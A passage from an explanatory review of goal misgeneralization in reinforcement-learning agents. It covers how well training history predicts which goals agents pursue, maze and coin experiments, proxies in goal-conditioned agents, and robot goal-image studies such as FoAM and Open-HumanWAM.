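| All goals, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All goals, order ignored | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last goal only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

The last goal alone was clearly worse as a predictor. The order of training made a real difference when two goals shared a feature, but knowing the order added less than one percentage point overall. The model also did better than the alternatives when Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two.

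Agents that trained on more colours and shapes went after more kinds of object. Wider practice may therefore broaden what an agent pursues without helping it pick out the object a person has in mind. But the agents with the most varied goals also trained for twice as long as those with a single goal. Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one run per training history. They attribute the preference for shape partly to the type of network.

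### From mazes to goal photographs

All of these experiments vary the environment (the coin's position, the maze or the objects in it), not self-proposed goal images. The agents in the maze experiments had no goal photograph to follow and did not choose what to practise.

The logical argument also applies to goal-conditioned agents. If two interpretations of a goal photograph earn the same reward throughout practice, the reward cannot distinguish between them, whoever chose the photographs. The theorems about regret also apply if each "level" includes the goal photograph as well as the starting scene, but they still rely on the same idealized assumptions.

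The percentages do not carry over because they depend heavily on how the agent sees the world, even within one game. The dish game's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed each once, even ordinary training became fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. An agent that practises varied goals also has less opportunity to learn a proxy like "always go to the corner", because that proxy would fail for most of its goals. It is more likely to attend to the wrong part of the photograph.

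Plappert and colleagues' self-play method comes close to choosing goals by regret, because Alice earns points when Bob fails to reach a goal that is possible. If Bob had learned only to match the gripper's position, Alice would gain by leaving objects away from the gripper. But Plappert and colleagues designed the method to find difficult goals and did not use it to look for proxies.

The ambiguity is a practical problem for robots that follow goal images. *FoAM* (2024) notes that different tasks can end in identical images, so it also gives the robot a written instruction. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tests more directly what a robot infers from a goal image. Its policy, trained on both human and robot recordings, received goal images showing a person's hands in place of the robot's grippers, so it could not succeed by matching the gripper alone. The results fit the idea that training on both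 kinds of recording helps the robot understand the arrangement a person has shown. When ordinary goal images swapped the bins for toy cars and plush toys, the same policy sorted the toys accordingly, without further training.
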